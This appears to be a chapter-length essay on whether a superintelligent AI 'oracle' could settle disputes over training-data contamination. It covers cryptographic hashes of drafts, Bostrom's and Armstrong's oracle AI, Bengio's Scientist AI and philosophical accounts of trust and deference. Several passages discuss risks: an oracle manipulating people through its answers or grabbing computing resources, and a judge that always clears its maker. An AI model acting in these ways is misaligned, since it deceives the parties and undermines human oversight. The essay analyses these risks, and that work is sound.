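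Research can't be protected in the same way, because nobody can write a fresh Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians applied Sculley and colleagues' rule, they would have to treat every draft they typed into a chatbot as leaked. Most would find that intolerable now that they do so much of their work with these tools. They could at least use accounts whose contents the company has promised not to train on, and put a random string in each draft. But a filter that strips out identifying details might remove the string, so its absence from a model would be only weak evidence that the draft wasn't used in training.

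Sealed records would help with both access and lost evidence. Scientists used to establish priority by leaving a dated, sealed envelope with an academy. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file. The code changes if the file changes, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains. A mathematician could publish the hash of each draft on the day of writing. A company could deposit hashes of its training files, prompts and agents' messages with an outside body before it announced a result, and promise to keep the originals for some years. If a dispute arose, a judge could confirm that the files it received had not changed since they were hashed. The company could still leave a file out of the deposit, so the outside body would need to watch it compile the list.

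## What does it mean to trust an AI as an oracle?

With sealed records and better statistics, people could check part of a superintelligent judge's work, but they would have to take the rest on trust. A mathematician who says she trusts the judge may mean that she expects it to be right and honest, or only that her case now depends on it.

### The idea of an oracle

GreaterWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for a question-answering superintelligence. In December 2005, a member of a mailing list described the oracle as Bostrom's preferred way to build a superintelligence. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that this "might be too strong", because he had no settled opinion. He then argued, as people still do, that the goal of answering a question seems easier to specify than the goal of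 improving the world. His example was an instruction to find the most accurate answer within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. One alternative under discussion was an AI that would remake the world according to humanity's considered wishes, which is much harder to write down as an instruction.

The other member, Michael Wilson, had objected that an oracle asked for a plan can reshape the world through whoever carries it out. Bostrom agreed that the people who could ask questions would be very powerful and that someone would have to limit who could ask. In a contamination dispute, this power includes choosing what to ask. A company that controlled the questions could ask whether anyone had looked up Buckmaster's data, publish a truthful "no", and never ask about training.

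Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, gave the idea its usual definition and cautiously concluded that an AI that only answers questions would probably be safer than one free to act. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, makes the argument most relevant to judging. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an AI to act on its own, each group would want it to have that group's values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. The paper even says that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter for a safe oracle.

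This is a good reason to want an oracle in a dispute between people who disagree about what they owe each other. OpenAI and Buckmaster could both accept an accurate answer about whether his drafts were in the training data. But the argument exaggerates how much they would agree on, because a party that knows it is guilty would prefer an inaccurate answer, and because the agreement covers only questions of fact. GreaterWrong distinguishes systems that answer factual questions from those that answer "what ought we to do?", and describes the second kind as no easier to build safely than an AI that acts on its own, because they would need a full account of human values. So a factual oracle could rule on access and influence, but not on what OpenAI should do about them.

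The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anything could be only an oracle. According to GreaterWrong's summary of his argument, few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so some process must pick out the correct ones. Yudkowsky counts that process as pursuing a goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so a capable enough oracle might try to take over anything it could use for computing. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, also expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate people through the content of their answers.

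Yudkowsky's argument is incomplete, because a pocket calculator also picks out the correct answer from many wrong ones and has no use for more silicon. A system that selects correct answers becomes dangerous when it also selects them for their effects on the world, and whether it does so depends on how its makers trained it. If they rewarded it for answers people liked, it may have learned to produce answers that people like. The builders of an oracle therefore have to find a way to train it without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

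### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt at this comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The intended uses are helping human scientists, checking the actions that other AIs propose, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. Settling disputes is not among them, but a contamination judge would need much the same qualities.

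A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out how the system would work and why it should be safe. Before training, a program rewrites most sentences in the training data as records that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. The predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did, and one explanation it must always consider is that the claim was true.

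OpenAI's statement that none of its agents saw the pair's work is an example. An ordinary language model trained on the statement gets better at writing similar text. A Scientist AI would treat the statement as a careful human judge treats the word of an interested party. It would take as given only that OpenAI published the statement in September 2026. It would then estimate the probability that the statement was true, and weigh this against other explanations for why OpenAI made it, such as an incomplete search of the company's records.

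For any statement *y* and context *x*, the trained predictor gives a probability, written Q(*y* | *x*), that *y* is true in *x*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. The predictor can answer in one step, or a component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and combines the probabilities, and people can read the statements afterwards. In a contamination dispute, the intermediate statements might be that a draft entered the training data in August and that one lemma appears only in that draft and the final proof.

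The paper calls the system "disinterested" because its developers never reward or select it for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. They define an honest predictor as one that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that its answers are determined by the data, the starting assumptions and the model's design, and not by anyone's preferences about the outcome. Calibration means that claims made with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten. Such a predictor can still be wrong, because its data may be misleading or it may have too little computing power to get close to its target.

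The main theorem concerns the risk that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor. In simplified form, it states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof groups all the predictors that training could produce by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in every group, and training made dangerous ones at most a hundred times as common, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

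The theorem covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but one wrong answer is enough to clear a guilty company. Protecting the predictor's maker across many disputes would require a coordinated pattern of errors, which ought to be rare. But the theorem gives hardly any assurance about a particular ruling on Buckmaster's drafts. For that, people would have to rely on the separate argument that the predictor is accurate, which holds only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

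The paper acknowledges several gaps. It specifies what the program that rewrites the raw material must achieve but does not supply the program, on which everything else depends. It leaves out harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The design only partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which arises because a network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words. Nor does the paper guarantee that the predictor would converge on the truth about morality. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, has promoted the work by claiming that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the paper supports this only under assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a full-scale system.

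LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia, and on September 16 it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models and guards against their worst behaviour. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article about the project, gives 2027 as the date for the first working products, so no Scientist AI was available to settle the disputes of September 2026.

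If LawZero succeeds, its system would have one great advantage over a judge from OpenAI or Anthropic because its maker is not a party to these disputes. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. But two governments now stand to supply most of its money, and Nvidia sells chips to the AI companies that LawZero's system might have to judge. These ties are weaker than ownership, but the losing side in a dispute would certainly bring them up.

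### Reliance and trust

Even if such a system were almost always right, many philosophers would say that people rely on it, as they rely on a bridge, rather than trust it. Annette Baier drew this distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. For Baier, trusting people means making oneself vulnerable to them while counting on their good will.

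Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), distinguished trust from mere reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. Someone who trusts a friend is ready to feel betrayed if the friend lets them down and grateful if the friend doesn't. Someone whose car breaks down may be furious but has no reason to feel betrayed. Holton also thought that people can decide to trust before they have the evidence. A shopkeeper may trust a new employee who has been convicted of theft with the till, partly in the hope that the trust will do him good. This reason for trusting early doesn't apply to an AI judge. The employee may try to live up to the shopkeeper's confidence, but Thom's decision to trust a finished model doesn't change its parameters.

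Mark Ryan applied these ideas to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), a response to guidelines for "trustworthy AI" published by a European Commission expert group. Ryan grants that an AI can satisfy the least demanding account of trust, on which trusting something means predicting that it will perform well. But he regards this as reliance rather than trust. He argues that real trust requires the other party to be moved by good will or answerable for what it does, and that an AI has no feelings and can't bear responsibility. He also thinks that talk of trusting AI is harmful, because people who say that an AI betrayed them may stop blaming the company that built it.

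One reply is to keep the word "trust" but give it a less demanding meaning. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber trusts her rope when she puts her weight on it and thinks only about the rock. On this account, people can trust a machine that has no feelings towards them, and can even feel betrayed when it fails. After a few years of good verdicts, people would probably come to trust an AI judge in this way. The danger is that they would then be slow to notice if it became unreliable.

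Another reply is to trust the AI's makers instead of the AI. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that trust belongs between people, and that society should hold the makers and owners of AI accountable for it. Patients already do something similar when they rely on a scanner and trust the hospital. But hospital staff understand roughly how a scanner can fail. The makers of a superintelligence might mean well and still not know why it answered as it did, so their sincerity wouldn't show that the AI was sincere.

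Much of this disagreement is about whether relying on a machine can be called trust. Ryan is right on the point that matters in a dispute: somebody has to answer for a wrong verdict, and a machine can't. If an AI wrongly ruled that Mestre's conversations had played no part in the enzyme discovery, he would need a person or an institution that could admit the mistake and put it right. He would be owed that whether he had trusted the AI or merely relied on it.

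Ross Anderson explains in his textbook *Security Engineering* (2001) that security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the system's security, and trustworthy if it won't fail. In his example, an intelligence officer caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. An AI appointed as final authority would be trusted in this sense from its first day, even if Thom didn't believe a word it said, because its verdict would decide his claim. Less would depend on the same AI if it were only an adviser.

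Engineers try to keep the number of trusted components in a system small, because each is another way for the system to fail. Relying on an AI to judge contamination would also mean trusting several other components, including the software that copies the company's records to the AI and the employees who decide which records are relevant. Even an honest oracle can give the wrong answer if the logs it reads have been doctored.

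### Deference as a formula

Philosophers who work with probability have tried to state exactly what it means to trust an expert's opinion. The simplest rule is

P(A | the expert's probability for A is *x*) = *x*.

A is any claim, such as the claim that Thom's chats influenced OpenAI's proof, and P is the probability assigned by the person who defers. Suppose Thom starts at 50% and then learns that the judge's probability is 7%. If he follows the rule, his own probability becomes 7%. He can do this without discarding his own reasons, although some philosophers think that deferring to an authority also requires discarding them. But the rule assumes that he knows nothing relevant that the judge does not. If he has also heard an employee admit to reading his chats, he should tell the judge before he adopts its probability.

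The rule fails when the expert is unsure of its own opinions. Suppose Thom learns all the judge's probabilities at once and applies the rule to the claim that these are the judge's probabilities. He has just learned that this claim is true, so he assigns it 100%. The rule requires the judge to assign it 100% too, so the judge must be certain what its own probabilities are. Real experts seldom have that certainty. A judge might assign 60% to a claim and suspect that it would settle on a different number after another week of calculation. Under the rule, nobody could consistently defer to such a judge, even if its record were excellent.

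Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues proposed a better rule in *Deference Done Better* (2021). They call it total trust. For a single claim, it requires that

P(A | the expert's probability for A is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

for every threshold *t*. If Thom learns only that the judge puts the probability of influence at 80% or more, his own must be at least 80%. The full rule extends this from claims to quantities, such as the number of months of work that a draft saved. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, the person's own estimate must be at least *t* too.

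Total trust allows for a judge that is too cautious. Suppose a judge reports only 60% or 40%, each half the time, and Thom knows that there was influence whenever it reports 60% and none whenever it reports 40%. Under simple deference, he would be only 60% confident of influence after a report of 60%, when he ought to be certain. Total trust permits him to be certain, because here it requires only that his confidence be at least 60% when the judge reports 60% and at most 40% when it reports 40%.

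Dorst and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to a willingness to let the expert decide. A person totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, the person expects the choice that is best by the expert's probabilities to turn out at least as well as any option the person could settle on now. One half of the proof is short. Suppose Thom values a published correction at 1 − *t* if there was influence, and counts it as a loss of *t* if there was not. A correction is then worth making when the probability of influence is above *t*. If he lets the judge decide, there will be a correction whenever the judge's probability is at least *t*, and in those cases he expects to gain, on average,

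P(A | the judge's probability for A is at least *t*) − *t*.

If this were negative, he would do better to rule out a correction than to leave it to the judge. So a person willing to let the judge make every such decision must satisfy the rule for every *t*. The other half, that total trust is enough for decisions of every kind, is harder to prove.

The theorem is a weaker argument for an AI arbiter than it may appear, because it only compares letting the expert decide with choosing before hearing from the expert. With an adviser, people can listen to the expert and then choose for themselves. Suppose a correction is worthwhile only above 70%. The cautious judge never goes above 60%, so as an arbiter it would never order a correction. As an adviser, it would report 60%, and Thom, who knows what that means, would correctly ask for one. The two roles lead to equally good decisions only if the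 judge's figures need no interpretation, or if people interpret them badly.

The best choice given the expert's probabilities also depends on the values of the person who defers. OpenAI and Buckmaster would weigh the harm of a false accusation against that of a false acquittal differently, so they might agree on a probability of 30% and still want different rulings. Total trust also depends on how a person's own opinions relate to the expert's, so OpenAI could totally trust a judge that Buckmaster had good reason not to trust at all.

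The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many possibilities and that the expert's beliefs obey the laws of probability in each of them. A neural network's beliefs are not guaranteed to obey those laws. Bengio and colleagues describe the quick, one-step answers of such a network as potentially incoherent, which is one reason they add the Explainer. The most important assumption for an oracle is that decisions rest on what the expert actually believes, but people see only what it reports. They can apply the same mathematics to the reports by treating each one as the expert's opinion. They would then have to be confident that the reports are both honest and well informed.

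### Competence and sincerity

A judge can therefore fail by reaching the wrong conclusion, or by reaching the right one and reporting something else. A calculation shows how much the second failure matters, even when it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of contamination before the judge looks at the case, and the judge errs 1% of the time whether or not there is contamination. A "clean" verdict then has a 1% chance of being wrong.

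Now add a 5% chance that the judge always clears its maker, whatever it finds, and suppose that its maker is the accused. It would clear a contaminated result with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

and a clean result with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9905.

The chance that a "clean" verdict is wrong is then

0.0595 / (0.0595 + 0.9905) ≈ 0.057,

or about 5.7%. A small suspicion of bias has made the verdict nearly six times as likely to be wrong.

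Greater intelligence would do little to fix this. A judge that never made an honest mistake, but carried the same 5% suspicion of dishonesty, would still be wrong in 4.8% of its "clean" verdicts. If the original judge stayed as fallible as before but the suspicion fell to 1%, the figure would drop to 2%. Once a judge is fairly good, its makers would gain more by giving people reasons to believe it is honest than by making it more intelligent.

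The suspicion affects only verdicts in the maker's favour. If the judge rules against its maker, the chance of error is still 1%, because a judge that always cleared its maker would never rule that way. Lawyers give extra weight to admissions against a party's interest for the same reason. A single such ruling would also prove that the judge doesn't always clear its maker, but it could still have a subtler bias, ruling against its maker in small cases and protecting it when a Millennium problem is at stake.

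Honest mistakes and bias would also look different over many cases. In a hundred disputes where the maker was at fault, an unbiased judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly clear it about once, while a judge biased toward the maker would clear it every time. A good record in disputes between other parties is strong evidence that the judge is competent, but almost no evidence about whether it is biased toward the maker.

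Nobody can measure the 5% chance of bias as they can an error rate, so people will estimate it from their opinion of the maker. An OpenAI researcher might put the chance of bias in an OpenAI judge at 0.1%, which would give a "clean" verdict a 1.1% chance of being wrong. Thom, who already considers one of the company's answers dishonest, might put the chance of bias at 30%, which would give the same verdict about a 24% chance of being wrong. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same verdict and the same 1% error rate.

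Scientist AI's design is meant to lower this figure. If the developers never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, training gives it no incentive to clear its maker. That would improve on a judge trained to win the approval of the maker's own staff. But the maker can introduce a bias without changing the training method. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could engineer the data or the starting assumptions so that even the ideal answer does harm, and their argument requires that nobody has. A company could also get a "clean" verdict from an honest judge by withholding Buckmaster's drafts, so the 5% has to cover everyone who handles the evidence as well as the AI.

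## When should people put the oracle's judgement in place of their own?

Suppose OpenAI and Buckmaster both had good evidence that an AI judge was competent and honest. They could weigh its verdict along with everything else they knew, or they could set aside the opinions they already held about the case and adopt the judge's. Philosophers call the second policy pre-emption and have argued about it since the 1980s, at first mostly with governments in mind.

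### Raz's arbitrator

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority's directive replaces the reasons the authority was meant to weigh, rather than merely being added to them. He calls this the pre-emption thesis and illustrates it with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's job is to weigh the reasons that already apply to them, such as who promised what. Once the arbitrator decides, the loser should act on the decision and stop acting on those reasons. If he weighs them all again and counts the decision as one more consideration, going to the arbitrator served no purpose.

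According to Raz's normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that apply to him by following that person's directives than by relying on his own judgement. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. The authority must try to base its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs, and acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. A wise aunt might choose a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but that doesn't give her the authority to choose one.

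Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better by obeying is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A brilliant accountant doesn't acquire the right to give orders to people whose finances are a mess. An oracle could likewise judge every contamination dispute correctly and still have no right to end one. Raz's arbitrator has that right because the two people agreed to abide by the decision, though Kirby explains that Raz gave consent only a marginal role in justifying authority.

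### Authority over beliefs

Darwall's objection is less of a problem for beliefs, because a person can be worth believing without having a right to command. Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory to beliefs in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that I should take someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing what that person believes is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. The authority's belief then becomes a reason that replaces my own reasons on the question. I needn't forget my reasons, but my belief should no longer rest on them. This demands more than the formal deference principle, which lets people keep their reasons.

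The main argument for pre-emption, which Zagzebski took from Raz, is about track records. Suppose a mathematician judges contamination cases correctly 70% of the time and an oracle does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 cases, they will agree on about 680 and disagree on 320. In the disagreements, the oracle will be right 285 times and the mathematician 35 times. If she always adopts the oracle's verdict, she will be right in 950 cases. Suppose instead that she gives her own opinion some weight and sides with herself in the one in five disagreements where she feels most sure. If her confidence is no guide to when she is right, she will gain 7 cases and lose 57, leaving her right in 900.

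She gave her opinion too much weight, but this doesn't show that she should have given it none. If she had known both error rates and combined the two opinions correctly, she would have sided with the oracle in every disagreement and been right 950 times, the same as if she had deferred. She would also have known how confident to be in each verdict, because the oracle is right about 98% of the time when the two agree and 89% of the time when they disagree. Someone who discards her own opinion is left with 95% for every case and can't tell which verdicts to check again. The practical argument for pre-emption is that people are bad at weighing their own opinion against the oracle's, especially when they have a stake in the answer, as Buckmaster and OpenAI do.

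The argument also assumes that the oracle is honest. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's first examples concern an authority's beliefs, not its testimony.

### Lackey's and Jäger's objections

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection concerns people raised in a terrorist group or among white supremacists. They will choose their authorities by the standards they learned there, and may conscientiously judge that these authorities are more likely to be right than they are. If they then replace their own reasons with the authorities' beliefs, they lose the doubts that might have led them out. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey (2016) rejects any general policy, including always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's and always adding the two together.

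Jäger (2022) replies in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, that racists are not authorities if an authority must actually be in a better position to know. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authority and can't tell. Hexsel defends a narrower form of pre-emption that permits disagreement in a limited range of cases, and argues that it would not leave people at the mercy of predatory experts. With an AI judge, the main danger is picking the wrong authority. OpenAI's researchers, for example, might sincerely consider their own model the best judge available because they learned what good judgement looks like partly from using it.

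One of Jäger's own objections is that an authority may not know everything a layperson knows. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight that passed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, though the instructor had apparently never heard Bocheński's reasons for the original plan. The philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann answer that when a layperson has an equally good way to find out, the question is no longer within the authority's domain. For example, if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and see. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose her authority on the question even when people looked up and found that she was right.

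Another objection to pre-emption comes from the philosopher Katherine Dormandy. She argues that when a layperson has a good reason to agree with an authority, that reason and the authority's belief together support the conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. Defenders of pre-emption reply that this counts the same evidence twice if the authority has already considered the layperson's reason. Jäger doubts that anyone can establish this, because the fact that an authority relied on a reason is different from the reason itself. That is true, but two different pieces of evidence can still overlap completely. For example, Mestre's conversations with Claude can raise the probability of influence after an honest judge's verdict if the judge never saw them, but not if it has already read them and weighed them correctly.

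Jäger also objects that pre-emption is bad for understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where the others went wrong, not to swap their reasons for hers. Sarah Wright argues that pre-emption would also encourage the authority to treat its own belief as a reason to ignore everybody else's. A contamination judge with that attitude would see no need to hear Buckmaster's comments on OpenAI's evidence. Still, Jäger accepts that pre-emption can be right when a layperson is completely clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Advocates of a superintelligent judge would say that everyone will be in that layperson's position.

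### Can an AI be an authority?

Some accounts of epistemic authority (authority over what to believe) would exclude an AI because they require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for them. Others require only that it be in a better position to provide knowledge. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) cites the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who holds an account of the second kind and concludes that some AI systems might qualify. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, and that a system can form an expert and an authority only together with a person who has properly mastered it.

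In a contamination dispute, their proposal would mean trusting an investigator equipped with an AI instead of the AI alone. That works well as long as the investigator can tell when the AI is wrong. With a superintelligence, she might be no better at this than Thom is, and then her presence would give the losing side someone to complain to but wouldn't make the verdict more accurate.

Lange grants that some AI systems could be authorities, but thinks the objections to pre-emption apply more strongly to them. An AI can miss something a user knows, just as a flight instructor can, but its impressive record makes the user more likely to assume it has thought of everything. AI systems can also shape what people read and believe without people noticing. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. Finally,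 an AI may give an answer without reasons, so a doctor who drops her own reasons for a diagnosis and adopts the AI's diagnosis has no medical reasons left.

Parts of this argument fit an image classifier better than a language model, which can express doubt and will supply reasons for almost anything. The point about infallibility is stronger and would apply most to a superintelligence. Lange is too generous in listing freedom from economic pressure among the attractions of artificial authorities, because the company that trains a model has a lot of money at stake even if the model has no salary to protect.

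In place of pre-emption, Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, on which people treat an AI's output as a weighty reason and combine it with their own. In practice, he says, users should withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it
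- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The rule ends with "Otherwise, U defers", where U is the user. So when none of the four grounds applies, the user follows the AI, as she would under pre-emption. She may keep her own reasons, but they don't change what she concludes.

With a superintelligence, the user's reasons about the case itself would hardly matter anyway. Suppose the oracle is right 99.9% of the time and Thom is right 60% of the time, again independently. The oracle's verdict then has a 99.93% chance of being right if they agree and a 99.85% chance if they disagree, a difference too small to change any sensible decision. When one side knows far more than the other, the total-evidence view gives practically the same results as pre-emption for weighing evidence about the case.

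Thom's own evidence keeps most of its value when he has reason to doubt the judge's honesty. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that his work influenced OpenAI's proof. He finds a similarity that is four times as likely if it did as if it did not, and the judge then clears OpenAI. If the judge is honest and errs once in a thousand cases, the similarity raises the chance of influence from 0.1% to only 0.4%. The judge in the earlier calculation never makes an honest mistake but has a 5% chance of always clearing its maker. With that judge, the similarity raises the chance from 4.8% to 16.7%. This holds even if the judge has already seen the similarity, because a judge that always clears its maker would have ignored it.

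Some of Lange's four grounds would matter more than others in such a case. If only one superintelligence existed, no comparably reliable source could disagree with it. New evidence would still matter. Mestre might remember that a colleague had uploaded their figures from an account that the judge never searched. He could then give the AI this information and ask for a new assessment, as Lange suggests. Evidence of bias would also matter, for the reason just given. The first ground would rule out deference from the start, because nobody can claim to have validated a judge for disputes like Buckmaster's until they have tested it on similar disputes whose answers they know. Lange thinks few current systems meet his requirements.

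### How could a novice tell?

A reliable oracle is little use to people who can't tell that it is reliable. In a passage Kirby quotes from *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 restatement of his theory, Raz held that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". On that view, if Thom had no reliable way to find out whether the oracle judges better than he does, it would have no authority over him, however good it was. Kirby finds other passages in Raz that point the opposite way, and Placani criticises the requirement itself in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement is reasonable for a dispute between suspicious parties, because a judge whose merits only its maker can see won't convince anyone else.

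Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she knows too little to assess their claims. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, qualified people's assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A person deciding whether to believe a superintelligence over a human expert, or over another AI, has the same problem in an extreme form.

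The oracle's arguments would be of little use in judging its expertise. Goldman thought that a novice who can't judge the content of a debate might still notice who answers objections better, and take that as a sign of expertise. But a superintelligence could presumably win a debate from either side, so winning would show very little about which side was true. Agreement among other AI systems would count only if they had reached their views independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Agreement among copies of one model would add similarly little. No human examiner would be qualified to award credentials based on the oracle's reasoning. An examiner could certify only that it had passed certain tests, so its credentials would just reflect its track record.

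The judge's interests and track record would be better evidence. Thom doesn't need to understand a neural network to find out who paid for the judge, who trained it, and whether they stood to gain from the verdict. Any goals the judge acquired in training would be much harder to discover, so finding no financial conflict of interest would settle only part of the question. Goldman put most hope in track records, because anyone can later check some claims that only experts can make. For example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but everyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

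Public events seldom confirm a contamination verdict, such as a finding that a draft made one approach slightly more attractive to a model. Some of the judge's other claims would be easier to check. If it said that a deleted file survives in a particular backup, an engineer could go and look. A good record on such claims would be evidence of skill at finding files, but people would be tempted to conclude much more from it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, call this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans. Users may then trust it with rarer diseases that it handles badly.

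### The effect of displayed reasoning

Lack and colleagues mainly discuss chain of thought, the intermediate text that many language models produce before an answer. Companies often show users this text or a summary of it. It can improve the answer, but studies have found that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached it. Lack and colleagues argue that sentences such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a careful thinker. People defer to the system when they also believe that it knows more than they do, and the displayed reasoning then makes it look like something whose judgement could replace theirs. Looking like a thinker isn't enough on its own, since people know plenty of human thinkers whose advice they wouldn't take.

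The paper makes an argument without data of its own, and it states that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Its evidence comes from experiments on related matters. Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. In a clinical study, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Xu and colleagues found that explanations made lay people more inclined to follow an AI's diagnoses of skin disease uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These results make the argument plausible, but random citations and medical explanations are not chains of thought, and nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to accept a verdict against themselves. A losing party might be far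 more suspicious of the reasons than a patient would be.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They compare AI tools with drugs, which doctors may properly prescribe on the strength of good trials without knowing exactly how they work. The comparison is less helpful here, because no trial has yet shown that an AI judge gets contamination disputes right. A blanket rule would also discard reasons that people can check, along with mere reassurances such as a claim to have considered both sides carefully. For example, the judge might report that a lemma on page 40 matches a draft of August 12, and that a particular training file contains the draft. The parties could then open the file and rely on that, so it would matter much less whether the judge had described its own thinking truthfully.

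### Facts and values

The questions so far have been about facts of access and influence. Suppose the judge finds that without Buckmaster's drafts, the agents' chance of success would have fallen from 80% to 60%. Somebody still has to decide whether that is too much influence for OpenAI to claim the proof as its own, and whether Buckmaster deserves authorship, thanks or nothing. If the oracle is much better than people at everything else, it may seem arbitrary not to defer to it on these questions too.

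In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath observes that most people think it normal to believe an expert about the age of a fossil, but find it odd when someone who knows all the relevant facts believes an act is wrong only because somebody else says so. She thinks this is a puzzle for anyone who holds that there are objective moral facts. If there are, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and it should be sensible to defer to those people.

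In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes a woman called Eleanor who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about a slightly different case. Hills argues that people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons, so they should treat moral testimony as advice to think about instead of simply believing it.

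Her argument applies quite well to academic credit. Besides working out who deserves credit for one proof, mathematicians have to decide whom to thank in their next paper and what to tell their students about typing drafts into a chatbot, usually with no judge to ask. If an oracle told them that a fall from 80% to 60% calls for an acknowledgement but not co-authorship, and they didn't understand why, they would need to consult it again when the figures were 80% and 55%.

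A track record is also harder to establish for questions of value. An oracle could show that it can find lost files by finding a thousand of them, but nobody has a thousand questions of fairness with independently confirmed answers to test it on. People could check whether its moral verdicts agreed with their own, but that would mainly give them reason to trust it on questions where they had little need of its help. Raz's independence condition is another reason for caution, because mathematicians partly created their own rules of credit and may reasonably care about making those rules themselves, even if someone else would make slightly better ones.

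Still, an outsider might apply even a vague standard more fairly than OpenAI or Buckmaster would, because people are poor judges of how much credit they deserve. The parties also wouldn't have to believe a ruling to obey it. As Jäger notes, McMyler points out that a person can follow a practical authority without trusting it to command the right thing, but can't believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. Buckmaster could accept a ruling that he gets an acknowledgement and still think he deserved more.

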